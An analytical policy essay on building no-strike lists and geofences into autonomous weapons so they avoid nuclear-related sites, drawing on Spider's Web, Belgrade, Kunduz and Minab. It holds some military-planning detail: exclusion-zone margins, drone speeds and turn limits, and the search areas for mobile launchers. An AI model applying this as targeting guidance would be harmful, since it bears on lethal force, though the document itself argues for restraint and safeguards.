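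Its weakness is that armed weapons may pass directly over the radar. If one malfunctions there, or its software mistakes part of the site for a target outside it, there is no distance left in which to recover. The radar's crew may also shoot at a drone that was only passing over, and the wreckage could fall on the antenna.

An adversary can also check a no-entry zone more easily than a no-attack rule. CNAS classes the position and movement of uncrewed systems as verifiable by outsiders, but not the rules of engagement in their software. If a crew tracked hundreds of drones over several weeks and none came within 1.4 kilometres, it would have some evidence of a no-entry rule. But if drones regularly flew overhead without attacking, the crew could hardly tell whether the drones were obeying a no-attack rule or heading for another target.

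A government could put a no-attack zone inside a no-entry zone. A weapon that crossed the outer boundary by mistake would switch its warhead to safe and turn back while still some distance from the site. This arrangement closes off as much ground as a no-entry zone alone, but protects the site better if a weapon crosses the outer boundary with its computer still working.

### Front lines, harbours and runways

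If a front line ran past the middle of the radar site, the missile's no-entry zone would cover nearly 10 kilometres of the line and the drone's would cover about 2.8. The adversary could put artillery in that stretch and fire from it. This is a realistic risk at Russia's Voronezh warning radar near Kaliningrad, which stands in an exclave between Poland and Lithuania, where a war with NATO could bring ground forces close to it. The attacker could still use operator-controlled drones and its own artillery against guns inside the zone, so a limit that applies only to autonomous weapons would not leave its troops defenceless.

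Sometimes the available distance is fixed, and the planner has to work backwards from it, which EASA calls the "reverse" method. Suppose troops are fighting 1 kilometre from the centre of the site and their commander wants autonomous drones to operate over them. After subtracting allowances for the site, the errors and the warhead, the planner has 150 metres left for reacting and turning. A drone that banks at 30 degrees can stay within that distance only if it flies at 24 m/s (about 86 km/h) or less. A helicopter-style drone could easily fly that slowly, but many fixed-wing munitions could not.

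A harbour that shelters missile submarines needs a zone that follows its shape. Around a harbour 3 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide, the drone's zone would extend 890 metres beyond the harbour's edge and cover about 13 square kilometres. A circle that gave the same protection would cover 19 square kilometres, and the extra area would probably include civilian docks or the anchorage where warships wait. Either shape also protects any attack submarines, surface ships and fuel tanks in the harbour.

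How much of an air base stays open to attack may depend on the weapon. If a nuclear warhead store stands at one end of a 3-kilometre runway, the drone's no-entry zone covers nearly half the runway, and aircraft parked at the other end can still be attacked. The missile's no-entry zone covers the whole base. If an air base lay 2 kilometres from a nuclear headquarters, as one might in a crowded city like Rawalpindi, the missile's no-entry zone would include the part of the base nearest the headquarters, but its no-attack zone would not.

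### How quickly a sighting goes stale

If a satellite saw a truck-mounted missile launcher at a known place some time ago, the launcher may now be anywhere within a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since the sighting. The area of the circle is

A = π (v × t)².

An hour after it is sighted, a launcher that can drive at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres, or twice the size of Luxembourg. After three hours the area is nine times larger, about 45,000 square kilometres, the size of Estonia.

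The weapon's flight time also enlarges the area that must be closed. A drone flying at 180 km/h needs two hours to reach a search area 360 kilometres away, so a launcher sighted at take-off could be anywhere in a circle of about 20,000 square kilometres when the drone arrives. In practice launchers cover less ground, because they need firm roads and often stop to hide. But even if a launcher could reach only a tenth of the 5,000-square-kilometre circle for a one-hour-old sighting, the planner would have to close 500 square kilometres to the drones, and that area might contain the air defences they were sent to attack.

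If a commander accepts a 5-kilometre zone around a launcher, and the drone's ordinary margin takes up 1.4 kilometres of it, the launcher has 3.6 kilometres left to move in, which it covers in a little over five minutes.

*A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* distinguishes static geofences, which come from a database of known places, from dynamic ones, which software generates in flight around obstacles such as other drones. A dynamic zone could follow a mobile launcher only if someone tracked the launcher continuously and kept sending its position to the weapon. Anyone who could do that could also destroy the launcher, so an adversary that learned of the zone might well be more alarmed that its launcher was being tracked than reassured that the weapon would avoid it.

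Bombers move much faster than launchers but need runways. An hour after being seen taking off, a bomber flying at 700 km/h could be at any suitable airfield within 700 kilometres. A planner would therefore have to protect airfields rather than aircraft, and as bombers disperse in a worsening crisis, the list would grow to include some airfields that also host fighters.

A missile submarine is easy to protect while it stays at its berth, because the harbour is a fixed site. If it leaves on the surface at 10 knots, after an hour it could be anywhere within 18.5 kilometres, which is about 540 square kilometres of sea if the coast is straight. In practice it has to follow a deep channel first, and a zone along the channel would cover it until it dives. That zone would also protect attack submarines and surface ships heading out to fight, so an opposing navy would be much more reluctant to put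 the channel off limits to its weapons than the berths.

### Missiles that look the same whatever they carry

China's DF-26, the dual-capable missile in Acton's wartime scenario, is mounted on a truck and can reach Guam. Acton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that China was enlarging its force of regional missiles, including dual-use ones, probably to gain more credible options for limited nuclear use. A DF-26 launcher would look the same to an American autonomous weapon whether it carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If crews can change the warhead in the field, correct intelligence about which type a launcher carries may be out of date within hours.

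Suppose one launcher in five carries a nuclear warhead and American forces cannot tell which. If they destroy three launchers, the chance that at least one was nuclear is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. The chance rises to 67 per cent after five and 89 per cent after ten. China would know which of the destroyed missiles were nuclear, but the United States might not.

Sparing every DF-26 would remove that danger, but the conventional ones could then fire at American air bases and ships without risk of attack by autonomous weapons. China would also have a reason to put more conventional missiles on the same kind of truck. Sparing none would leave the danger in place. Uncertainty about what some warhead stores contain poses a similar problem. Acton and colleagues warn that it could lead to unnecessary attacks on the stores in a conventional war between Russia and NATO. They propose that Russia and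 the United States inspect a few empty stores on each side, with radiation detectors if necessary. Such an inspection might let a planner leave a bunker off the no-strike list, but it would be little help with a truck that could collect a warhead the next day.

### The June 2025 attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked dual-capable aircraft in Operation Spider's Web. Kateryna Bondar's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* (CSIS) reports that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, planned the operation for more than 18 months and smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia, hidden in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers who apparently did not know what they were carrying parked near the air bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and 117 drones took off. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) puts the trucks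 5 to 10 kilometres from the bases and says the drones could fly little more than 10 kilometres. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) counts five target bases. The strike on one, Ukrainka, failed when the munitions exploded on the way.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, and Bondar gives a similar figure of more than 40. Outsiders could confirm fewer losses. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely toll at seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane, and reports that American officials believed about ten aircraft were destroyed. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) cites open-source estimates of at least 22 destroyed or damaged. The best-supported figure is about a dozen destroyed, because foreign officials and analysts of satellite images reached similar numbers.

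The Tu-95MS is part of Russia's nuclear force and counted under the New START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Liang describes firing conventional cruise missiles as its secondary role, but this role mattered most to Ukraine. The head of the SBU said that Russia had used the aircraft to bombard Ukraine "almost every night", according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Ukraine hits 41 strategic bombers at four Russian airbases in Operation Spiderweb*. A no-strike rule covering these bombers would have barred Ukraine from striking some of the aircraft that were attacking its cities.

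Basing information also goes out of date. Bondar notes that Russia had moved many of its Tu-95MS bombers from other bases to Olenya, in the Arctic. A zone drawn from an older list would have protected runways that many of the bombers had left.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Seven aircraft were about 13 per cent of the 52 Tu-95MS bombers that the Federation of American Scientists estimated were in service, a figure it called very uncertain. Russia also still had its land-based missiles and submarines. But Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU dismisses Russian 'Spiderweb' operation claims as cover for battlefield failures* (2025) reports that Russian officials later claimed Ukraine's foreign partners had supervised the operation. The SBU called this an excuse for Russia's failure. A Russian senator had made a similar suggestion about Washington after the Armavir strike.

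People controlled most of the operation. Operators outside Russia flew the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, using ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that keeps a drone stable when the signal lags. Bondar thinks AI probably helped operators aim, but found "no public confirmation" that any drone carried out an AI-assisted autonomous strike. CEPA says machine vision may have guided the drones in their final approach, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

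In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*, the SBU said that it had combined AI algorithms with manual control, and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue the mission along a preplanned route. A drone would be an autonomous weapon if it chose which aircraft to attack, but not merely for following a preplanned route. Nobody outside the SBU has confirmed that any drone chose its own target, and the SBU had an interest in making its technology sound impressive.

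A geofence on autonomous weapons would therefore probably not have prevented the attack, because people chose the bases in advance and steered the drones towards particular aircraft. The attack does expose a gap in a rule that only forbids weapons from crossing a boundary, since a truck parked 5 kilometres from the centre of a large air base might already be inside the zone when the drones take off. The software also needs a rule for weapons that start inside a zone, and the safest one is to block launch, or at least arming.

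### Limits by area, target type and approval

Since a zone cannot follow a moving force for long, a planner could instead protect the places the force uses. Garrisons are fixed sites, so the ordinary margin works for them. A zone around a garrison protects launchers best at the start of a war or crisis, before they disperse, and it puts few other targets off limits unless other units share the garrison. Once the launchers disperse, the planner needs to cover the dispersal areas, the forests and back roads where they hide. A dispersal area 50 kilometres square covers 2,500 square kilometres, which is less than the circle around a launcher last seen 45 minutes ago, and that circle keeps growing.

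Closing an area that size still puts the attacker at a significant disadvantage, particularly if the adversary moves air defences or conventional missiles into it. The attacker also has to know where the dispersal areas are, which is among the things an adversary most wants to hide. Neither zone would protect a launcher on the road between its garrison and its dispersal area. This limit therefore suits forces with few, remote patrol areas much better than DF-26 units, which could fire conventional missiles from a protected forest.

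Another approach is to bar attacks on a type of target, wherever it is. The simplest way is to leave the missile launcher's description out of the target library. This works well for weapons that look for something different. CNAS describes the Israeli Harpy as a loitering munition that finds radars by their emissions. It would not match a launcher that emits no signals. Leaving the launcher out works badly if the library contains a broad profile, such as "large military truck", that would also fit a launcher. The planner then has to narrow the profile or add a description of the launcher as something not to attack.

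Spider's Web suggests that such descriptions can be made. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Ukraine trained some of its recognition algorithms on pictures of Russian aircraft in Ukrainian museums. Software that can identify a Tu-95 as a target could in principle be programmed not to strike it.

The military advantage an attacker gives up by sparing a type of weapon depends on what else that type does. Russia's Yars missile carries only nuclear warheads, so an attacker would lose almost nothing in a conventional war by sparing its launchers. Sparing the Tu-95MS would protect a bomber that also fires conventional missiles, as Ukraine's case shows. Type limits also fail when smoke, camouflage or damage makes the software misidentify a target, and they give the adversary a reason to disguise ordinary trucks as protected launchers. Even so, a ban on attacking launchers like the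 Yars is better than trying to keep a geofence around them, because the ban does not depend on anyone knowing where they are.

The remaining substitute is a restricted target list in the weapon's software, which would make an autonomous weapon stop and request human approval before attacking certain classes of target, such as large missile launchers, heavy bombers and submarines. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that human oversight remains critical in Ukraine's engagement decisions, even though partial autonomy has advanced significantly, so the requirement would not be new to an army that uses drones heavily.

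Approval takes time and a working link. A missile at 250 m/s flies 15 kilometres in the minute an officer might spend considering a request, so the rule suits slow drones that can circle. If the link fails, the weapon has to abandon the attack, because a drone that carried on by itself, as the SBU says some of its drones did, would be attacking without approval. But under heavy jamming the rule amounts to a ban, which commanders would want to remove.

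An officer looking at a DF-26 through a drone's camera cannot tell what warhead it carries any better than the software can, but she may know which brigade the launcher belongs to and whether other intelligence has linked that brigade to nuclear warheads. Her headquarters can also count the launchers destroyed across the whole force. If the chance of having destroyed a nuclear missile reaches about half after three launchers, a fourth strike should probably need approval from someone who can also decide whether to stop the campaign.

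## Compiling the list and keeping it correct

A geofence around a radar works only if the radar is on the list with the right coordinates and the weapon carries that entry. The American armed forces have long kept no-strike lists, chiefly of hospitals, schools, embassies and other civilian places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01, 2009; revised 2015) sets out their procedure. A 2021 version may differ in detail.

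### From nomination to attack

Each regional commander, such as the head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, is responsible for that region's list and should appoint one No-Strike Coordinator to run it. The entries are stored in a central intelligence database that also holds information on targets. Every record has a code for the site's function (hospital, dam, embassy), and staff start a list by searching the database for all sites in a country with certain codes.

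Military units, intelligence agencies, other government departments and allies can nominate a site for the list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commands to expect some nominations by fax, by phone or from visitors. A good nomination gives the site's name, its coordinates and their source, and an outline of the perimeter. The 2009 version of the Joint Chiefs' guidance says street addresses are of little use. Both versions require the same accuracy for a protected site as for a target.

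The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) then verifies the function code. Its analysts and the regional command also look for common database errors, such as coordinates that mark only the centre of a city, two records for one site, or a name attached to the wrong identification number. If a site is in danger, the command can add it to the list immediately and verify it later.

The regional commander approves the list after lawyers, allied liaison officers and other staff have reviewed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 rules also let a commander approve the codes and the automated query instead, so that whatever the query returned counted as approved. This keeps the list current without anyone signing each change, but a site with the wrong code never appears, and nobody may notice that it is missing. The 2009 rules required an update at least once a year, but the corresponding passage in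 the 2015 version sets no minimum and leaves the timetable to each command.

Users get the no-strike list mainly through the database. Allies and units without access get it by e-mail, message or web posting. Commanders must pass it down to every level, and staff can display it as a layer on the maps they use to direct strikes.

A site loses its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Staff then give the record a second, "hostile" code, take the site off the no-strike list and put it on a target list, noting the time and the reason. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may do this. Forces can skip the procedure if troops are taking fire from the site, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike cannot wait.

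Before any attack, staff must check the target against the latest list. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs also said that imagery used to estimate harm to civilians should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander waives the limit and nothing suggests the area has changed.

### Where nuclear-related sites would fit

The American list has function codes for nuclear power stations, because hitting one could spread contamination. It has none for missile bases, warning radars or nuclear command posts, because these are military and the list covers sites that are civilian in function.

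Lawful targets that a government wants to spare belong on the restricted target list, which staff must keep separate from the no-strike list. Each entry gives the restriction, the reason for it, the command that requested it and the person who can approve an attack. The restriction may be political, and it may apply only to "specified means of engagement". An entry for an early-warning radar could therefore bar autonomous weapons and require the president's approval for any other attack. This would put the compromise suggested earlier into a form that American staffs already use. The no-strike list inside the weapon would be an extract from the restricted target list.

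The alternative is to add nuclear-related sites to the no-strike list itself, since the president or the defense secretary may change its categories. By 2015 the categories included facilities that support crewed spaceflight, which the 2009 version did not mention. But the ordinary rules for removing an entry would fit these sites poorly. A site comes off the list when it serves a military purpose, and a nuclear command post always does, so an officer following the rules could remove it on the first day of a war. The exception for troops under fire would also let a ground unit attack a warning radar if the radar's guards shot at the unit.

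The restricted target list is a better place for these sites, but commands compile it for particular war plans and operations, so a radar that no plan covers may have no entry. Its nuclear entries have to exist in peacetime and cover every country whose sites the government has decided to spare.

### NATO's lists

NATO's targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, uses the same kinds of list. The main difference is that a NATO commander depends on member states for most of the intelligence and nearly all the weapons. The North Atlantic Council, which decides by consensus of all members, approves the types of target that forces may attack. The commander's staff then builds lists from members' nominations, and a member can refuse to let its own forces strike a particular target.

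This arrangement makes it easy for a member to be more cautious than the alliance, but it does not guarantee that every weapon carries the same list. Each drone belongs to a member state, whose own technicians load its software. Every member with autonomous weapons would therefore hold its own copy of a common nuclear list, and a site added at NATO headquarters would be safe only after all of them had loaded the change. The alliance could require consensus to remove a site, which would be a useful check. Agreeing on the list in the first place would be harder, since three members have nuclear weapons and American guidance requires planners to keep the ability to strike some of the sites it would cover.

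### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress in July that officers had the correct street address for the headquarters but worked out its position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets, a method too imprecise for aiming a bomb.

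The no-strike check should have caught the error, but the databases still placed the embassy at its old address across the river, which it had left in 1996. Reviewers who checked the aim point therefore found nothing there to protect. Some American officials knew the embassy's new location, but it had not reached the databases. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right target and said so before the attack, but he could not stop it.

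The Chinese government rejected the explanation, as a government that had just lost a warning radar might.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was correctly entered on the no-strike list, and Médecins Sans Frontières had given the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan forces, most recently a few days before the attack.

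The American military's investigation, published in April 2016, found that the crew had taken off early to help troops in combat, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. A fault in the aircraft's communications equipment then prevented the crew from receiving information in flight. After a missile threat forced the aircraft off its planned orbit, the crew entered the coordinates of their target, a compound the Taliban had seized, but the sensors pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a building that matched the description they had been given and settled on the hospital.

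Shortly before firing at Kunduz, the crew sent the coordinates of their aim point to headquarters. Officers there had the no-strike list but failed to check the coordinates against it. Simple software would have found the match at once, which is a good reason to automate the check.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the internal report until after the elections at the earliest, and that the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Most public information about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, and other outlets repeat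 that account without independently confirming it.

Those officials said the main database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that satellite images had shown walls between the school and the neighbouring compound by around 2017, and a football field and brightly painted buildings a year later. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the one used for targeting. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the main record.

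The New York Times found that targeting staff had relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But pictures from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field. Either the imagery was older than reported or nobody recognised what it showed, so old imagery may not be the whole explanation.

Staff also seem to have relied on software for a check it was not doing. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some personnel at Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining targeting intelligence, to flag old or contradictory information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had reduced some of the work of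 preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody from the military's civilian-protection teams, which the Pentagon had cut, reviewed the site. Palantir later added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tool says it has already found anomalies.

The strike, the weapon and the school's presence are well established. The database explanation is detailed and plausible but not official. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the school had its own entry on the no-strike list, which American rules call for when a protected place lies inside a military site. If nobody had created that entry, staff comparing the two lists would have found no conflict, however careful they were.

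### When a weapon reads the list alone

In Belgrade and Minab, somebody had the correct information about the site, but it was not in the database. A weapon that checks the list without human review can use only what the database contains, so it would have repeated both mistakes. It would have avoided the mistake headquarters made in the Kunduz strike.

An outdated list may still protect a site that has closed, which puts a small area off limits to the attacker. Missing a site that has opened or moved since the last update is more dangerous. If a force listed Russia's main missile-warning command post but did not know that its staff had moved to a new bunker, the list would protect an empty building. Nothing in the list would stop the munition from treating the new bunker like any other military headquarters.

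A site listed with the wrong coordinates is as exposed as one missing from the list, and a machine is less likely than a person to detect the error. An analyst who finds a missile base marked in the middle of a city square will probably check it, while the weapon will draw its exclusion zone around the square. Coordinate formats are a common source of error. The Joint Chiefs suggest writing degrees, minutes and seconds separated by full stops, so that 45 degrees 30 minutes north begins "45.30". A program set up for decimal degrees would read that as 45.3 instead of 45.5, an error of about 22 kilometres, which no reasonable safety margin would cover. Maps drawn on an older national reference system can also shift a position by a hundred metres or more, at least twice the 50 metres allowed for coordinate errors in the earlier margin calculation.

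Software can catch many of these errors before anyone loads the list. It can reject an entry that lies in a lake or exactly on a city centre, and flag a site whose coordinates have moved more than a few hundred metres since the previous version. A person should check each flagged entry against recent imagery. But software cannot flag a site that nobody has entered, which would have been the problem if the Minab school had no record.

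Weapons may also carry different versions of the list. Suppose a ship loaded its munitions in March and an air base loaded its own in September, after staff had added a new radar to the list. If both groups search the same coast, only the second will avoid the radar. If the munitions share target information, one from the ship could pass the radar's position to the others as a valid target. Every list therefore needs a version number that weapons can compare before they cooperate. Where versions differ, the safest rule is to avoid any site on either list. This may protect a site that staff removed for good reason, but that error is less serious than attacking a site that should be protected.

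Deletion under pressure is harder to guard against because the person making the change may have a sound military argument. A commander who is losing aircraft to missiles guided with the help of a listed radar may ask the coordinator, who works for the commander, to remove the radar from the list. If the list is only a file on the staff's computers, the coordinator can delete the entry in a minute, and every weapon loaded afterwards will treat the radar as an ordinary target. This pressure is greatest in the fastest campaigns, when there is also the least time to object.

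### How many entries are wrong

Suppose the list has 400 entries and 5 per cent of them change each year because a command post moves, a radar closes or a navy starts using a different pier. That makes 20 changes a year. If staff refresh the list once a year and catch every change, the number of wrong entries rises from zero just after a refresh to about 20 just before the next one, and averages about 10 over the year.

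The delay before the new list reaches the weapon matters too. The number of wrong entries at the worst moment is

E = N × c × (T + L),

where N is the number of entries, c is the share that changes each year, T is the time between refreshes in years and L is the delay in loading the result. With a yearly refresh and a six-month delay, E is 400 × 0.05 × 1.5, or 30.

A single mission involves only part of the list. The last column below gives the chance that a search area containing five entries has at least one wrong, assuming no loading delay and errors spread at random.

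| Time between refreshes | Wrong entries just before a refresh | Chance that at least one of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 | 23% |
| Three months | 5 | 6% |
| One month | 1.7 | 2% |
| One week | 0.4 | 0.5% |

Refreshing the list monthly instead of yearly removes more than nine tenths of the errors. Refreshing it weekly instead of monthly removes far fewer, and might not be worth the analysts' time in peacetime. In war, the list goes out of date faster because leaders move to reserve posts and forces disperse. If one entry changed every day, a month-old list would have about 30 errors, more than a year-old list in peacetime.

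The calculation also assumes that each refresh catches every change. If analysts catch only 80 per cent, the missed changes carry over to the next year, and after several years the list settles at about 25 wrong entries just before each refresh and 5 just after. Repeated reviews reportedly missed Minab, so 80 per cent may be too high for sites that nobody is watching closely. Some wrong entries will be harmless, since a closed radar needs no protection, but a planner cannot know which ones.

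### Choosing a keeper

Four bodies could plausibly keep the list. The times are rough judgements.

| Keeper | Main strength | Time to make a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional targeting staff | Has the imagery, the coordinates and the link to the weapons | Hours or days | Works for commanders who may want entries removed |
| Nuclear command | Knows most about the adversary's nuclear forces | Days | Plans attacks on many of the same sites |
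| Foreign ministry | Knows what the government has promised and how the adversary may react | Weeks | Has little imagery and no link to the weapons |
| Joint commission with the adversary | Can settle disputes about which sites count | Months | May stop meeting when relations collapse |

A joint commission could keep only a list that both sides share, including any entries the adversary supplies. Such commissions have a discouraging record in wartime. The New START treaty set up a commission for American and Russian officials to discuss compliance, but Russia called off a session planned for November 2022, nine months after it invaded Ukraine. A list that had to change quickly during a war could not depend on such a body.

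The nuclear command (Strategic Command in the United States) knows the most about which sites belong on the list, but it also has the worst conflict of interest. Its planners might leave off an enemy command post because they hope to destroy it, and the omission would look like an oversight. A foreign ministry has no such motive, and American diplomats could have corrected the address of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade before the United States bombed it in 1999. But a foreign ministry would depend on the military for nearly all the other information.

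Regional targeting staff are best placed to keep the list because they already maintain lists and prepare weapons for missions. They are vulnerable to pressure from their own commanders, but a government can limit this by taking away the staff's power to delete entries. Strategic Command and the intelligence agencies would nominate sites and review the list, and the foreign ministry would check that it matched any public pledge.

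### Who signs and who audits

Adding a site should be easy. The American rules already allow a command to list an endangered place before anyone has verified it, and a nuclear list should work the same way. One officer could add a suspected command post in an hour, and analysts would have, say, 30 days to confirm it. A commander who disagreed could appeal, but the site would stay protected during the appeal. Cautious officers might fill the list with doubtful sites, so unconfirmed entries should lapse unless someone renews them.

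Removing a site should need two signatures from different chains of command. The regional commander could propose it, and the defence minister or a deputy could approve it after hearing from the nuclear command and the foreign ministry. Moving an entry's coordinates by more than a short distance should need the same approval, since shifting a zone 20 kilometres away has the same effect as deleting it. Approval may take days, even while a radar on the list is helping to shoot down aircraft. That delay is acceptable if crewed forces can still attack the radar with the necessary approval. If they cannot reach it, the political leaders who adopted the limit should decide what to do. Suspending the whole limit should need approval from a separate, higher authority.

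The auditor should not answer to anyone who keeps the list or attacks targets. In the United States, the Defense Department's inspector general could do the job. The log should record who made each change, when and why. The auditor would check the log, then compare a random sample of entries with fresh imagery. If 20 of 400 entries are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. A single error could be bad luck, but three or four would mean that the staff are updating the list too rarely.

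Checking a sample of the list's entries cannot reveal missing sites, so a second team has to search one region from scratch and compare results. Suppose the list has 40 sites there, the second team finds 30, and 27 appear on both. The second team found 27 of the 40 listed sites, or about two thirds. If it found the same share of all sites, the region has 40 × 30 / 27, or about 44. The list is therefore missing around four, including the three the second team found. This estimate is too low if both teams use the same images and overlook the same well-hidden bunkers, but it still gives the government some idea of how complete the list is.

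Audits cost money and produce nothing that a commander wants, so they are an obvious target for cuts. Civilian-protection teams were reduced before Minab, and the same could happen to auditors. A government that makes a public pledge should therefore fund the auditor separately.

### Reaching weapons already deployed

A munition may spend years in a depot or a ship's magazine, so a list loaded at the factory can be several years old at launch. If 5 per cent of the entries change each year, about 60 of the 400 would be wrong after three years without an update.

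The simplest solution is to load the list at the last moment, when crews have to connect to the weapon anyway to load the search area and target library. The planning software would select the sites within the weapon's range from the current list and write them to the weapon. With only nearby sites loaded, an enemy who recovers an unexploded munition, as investigators did in Zaporizhzhia, would learn a few entries instead of all 400.

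Kunduz shows how this can fail, since a crew is likely to skip a step in an urgent launch. The weapon should not arm if its list is missing or expired. A 30-day expiry would keep errors low in peacetime, but it could disable the whole stock of a unit cut off for five weeks, which commanders would find hard to accept. A longer period for isolated units, approved before the war, is better than a switch that lets any crew ignore the date. Ships and forward units can receive the list on a portable drive if their networks are down, provided the weapon checks a digital signature to confirm that the keeper issued it.

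Updating weapons in flight has limited value, at least for fixed sites. At 20 changes a year, the chance that any of the 400 entries changes during an eight-hour flight is about 2 per cent. At the wartime rate of one change a day, it is nearer 30 per cent, but heavy jamming would probably block updates in such a war, and staff might not learn of a new command post within eight hours anyway. Shorter flights and smaller search areas would reduce the risk more reliably than a radio link.

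## Sharing site locations with an adversary

The staff who keep a no-strike list could correct many of its errors by asking the adversary where its nuclear sites are. The adversary has a reason to answer, because an autonomous weapon cannot avoid a command post that is missing from its list. But the government that receives the locations could also use them to plan attacks if it later broke its promise to avoid the sites.

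### What a state gives away

The risk of disclosing a site depends on what the adversary already knows. A Voronezh radar stays in place for decades and is clearly visible in commercial satellite photographs, as are the piers at Île Longue and Faslane. An enemy would learn almost nothing new from a list of these sites. A reserve command post under an unmarked hill survives mainly because outsiders don't know where it is, and mobile missile launchers also depend on hiding. If Russia declared ten dispersal areas of 2,500 square kilometres each, an attacker could search 25,000 square kilometres instead of the country's 17 million, although it would probably already be looking mostly near the garrisons.

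An adversary can sometimes see a site without knowing what it does. The antennas at Beloomut are visible from orbit, like those of many other Russian communications hubs. An attacker would learn from a nuclear list which hubs carry orders to nuclear forces.

A simple comparison shows when a state gains by naming a site. Let a be the probability that an autonomous weapon attacks the site by mistake if its owner says nothing. Let d be the probability that the adversary attacks it deliberately if it knows the location, and k the probability that it already knows. Silence carries a risk of about a + k × d. Disclosure carries a risk of d, provided the weapons then avoid the site reliably. Disclosure therefore lowers the risk only if

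a > (1 − k) × d.

For a large radar k is 1, so the right-hand side is zero and disclosure helps even if mistakes are very unlikely. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the adversary has found a bunker, and a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken attack on it, disclosure helps only if the chance of a deliberate attack is below 1.25 per cent. Few governments would be that confident in a war. The comparison also understates the danger of disclosure because it treats each site separately. A mistaken strike would destroy one bunker, but an enemy with a complete list could attack all of them in the same hour.

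### The India-Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, under an agreement they signed on 31 December 1988. The idea arose after Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, in 1981 and Pakistan feared a similar raid on its own plants. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) prints the full text. The first article bars each country from any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation or facility in the other. The second requires each to send the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January and whenever there is a change.

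The agreement's definition covers reactors, fuel plants, radioactive stores, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other installation with nuclear fuel or material "in any form". It does not distinguish between civilian and military sites, although the Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other’s nuclear installations* describes the protected sites as civilian. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024), the most detailed study of the agreement, says that the lists include military sites without marking them as such. A warhead store might fit the definition, but an early-warning radar or a command post with no nuclear material would not.

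The India-Pakistan ban is also unconditional, whereas the protection that the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations can lapse in some circumstances. But the words "aimed at" in the agreement leave a gap for autonomous weapons, because a drone that hit a reactor through a navigation error would not have been aimed at it. The agreement therefore gives neither country a clear duty to build the list into its weapons. Mehmood presumes that both militaries load the coordinates into their missiles, guns and aircraft as places they may not hit, but he offers no direct evidence that they do.

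The only lists to become public, from 1999, give coordinates in degrees and minutes, without seconds. One minute of latitude is about 1.9 kilometres, so rounding to the nearest minute can put the listed point a little over a kilometre from the site. Mehmood adds 2 to 5 kilometres because the coordinates may mark only the general area, and concludes that a site could lie within 3 to 6 kilometres of the listed point. For some sensitive sites, the two governments give the position of a nearby town.

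Mehmood argues that this makes the lists useless for targeting. That is true for aiming a conventional missile, but a circle with a 6-kilometre radius covers 113 square kilometres, which is a small area for analysts with good satellite images to search. Vague coordinates also make geofences much larger. The drone in the earlier margin calculation needs a zone of about 6 square kilometres around a site whose position is accurate to 50 metres. The zone grows to about 59 square kilometres if the position could be wrong by 3 kilometres, and to about 170 if it could be wrong by 6 kilometres. A zone centred on the wrong town might not cover the site at all.

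India and Pakistan also disagree with outside readers, and perhaps with each other, about whether a list has to be complete. In January 1992 a news agency quoted unnamed Pakistani officials as saying that India had left out important sites. Neither government confirmed the report. Mehmood thinks an omission would not break the agreement, because each country may decide which sites to declare. But the text requires each party to report "its nuclear installations and facilities", which most readers would take to mean all of them, and it does not say that a party may choose. Akhtar and Neog say only that the two countries exchange the coordinates of "at least a set" of their sites.

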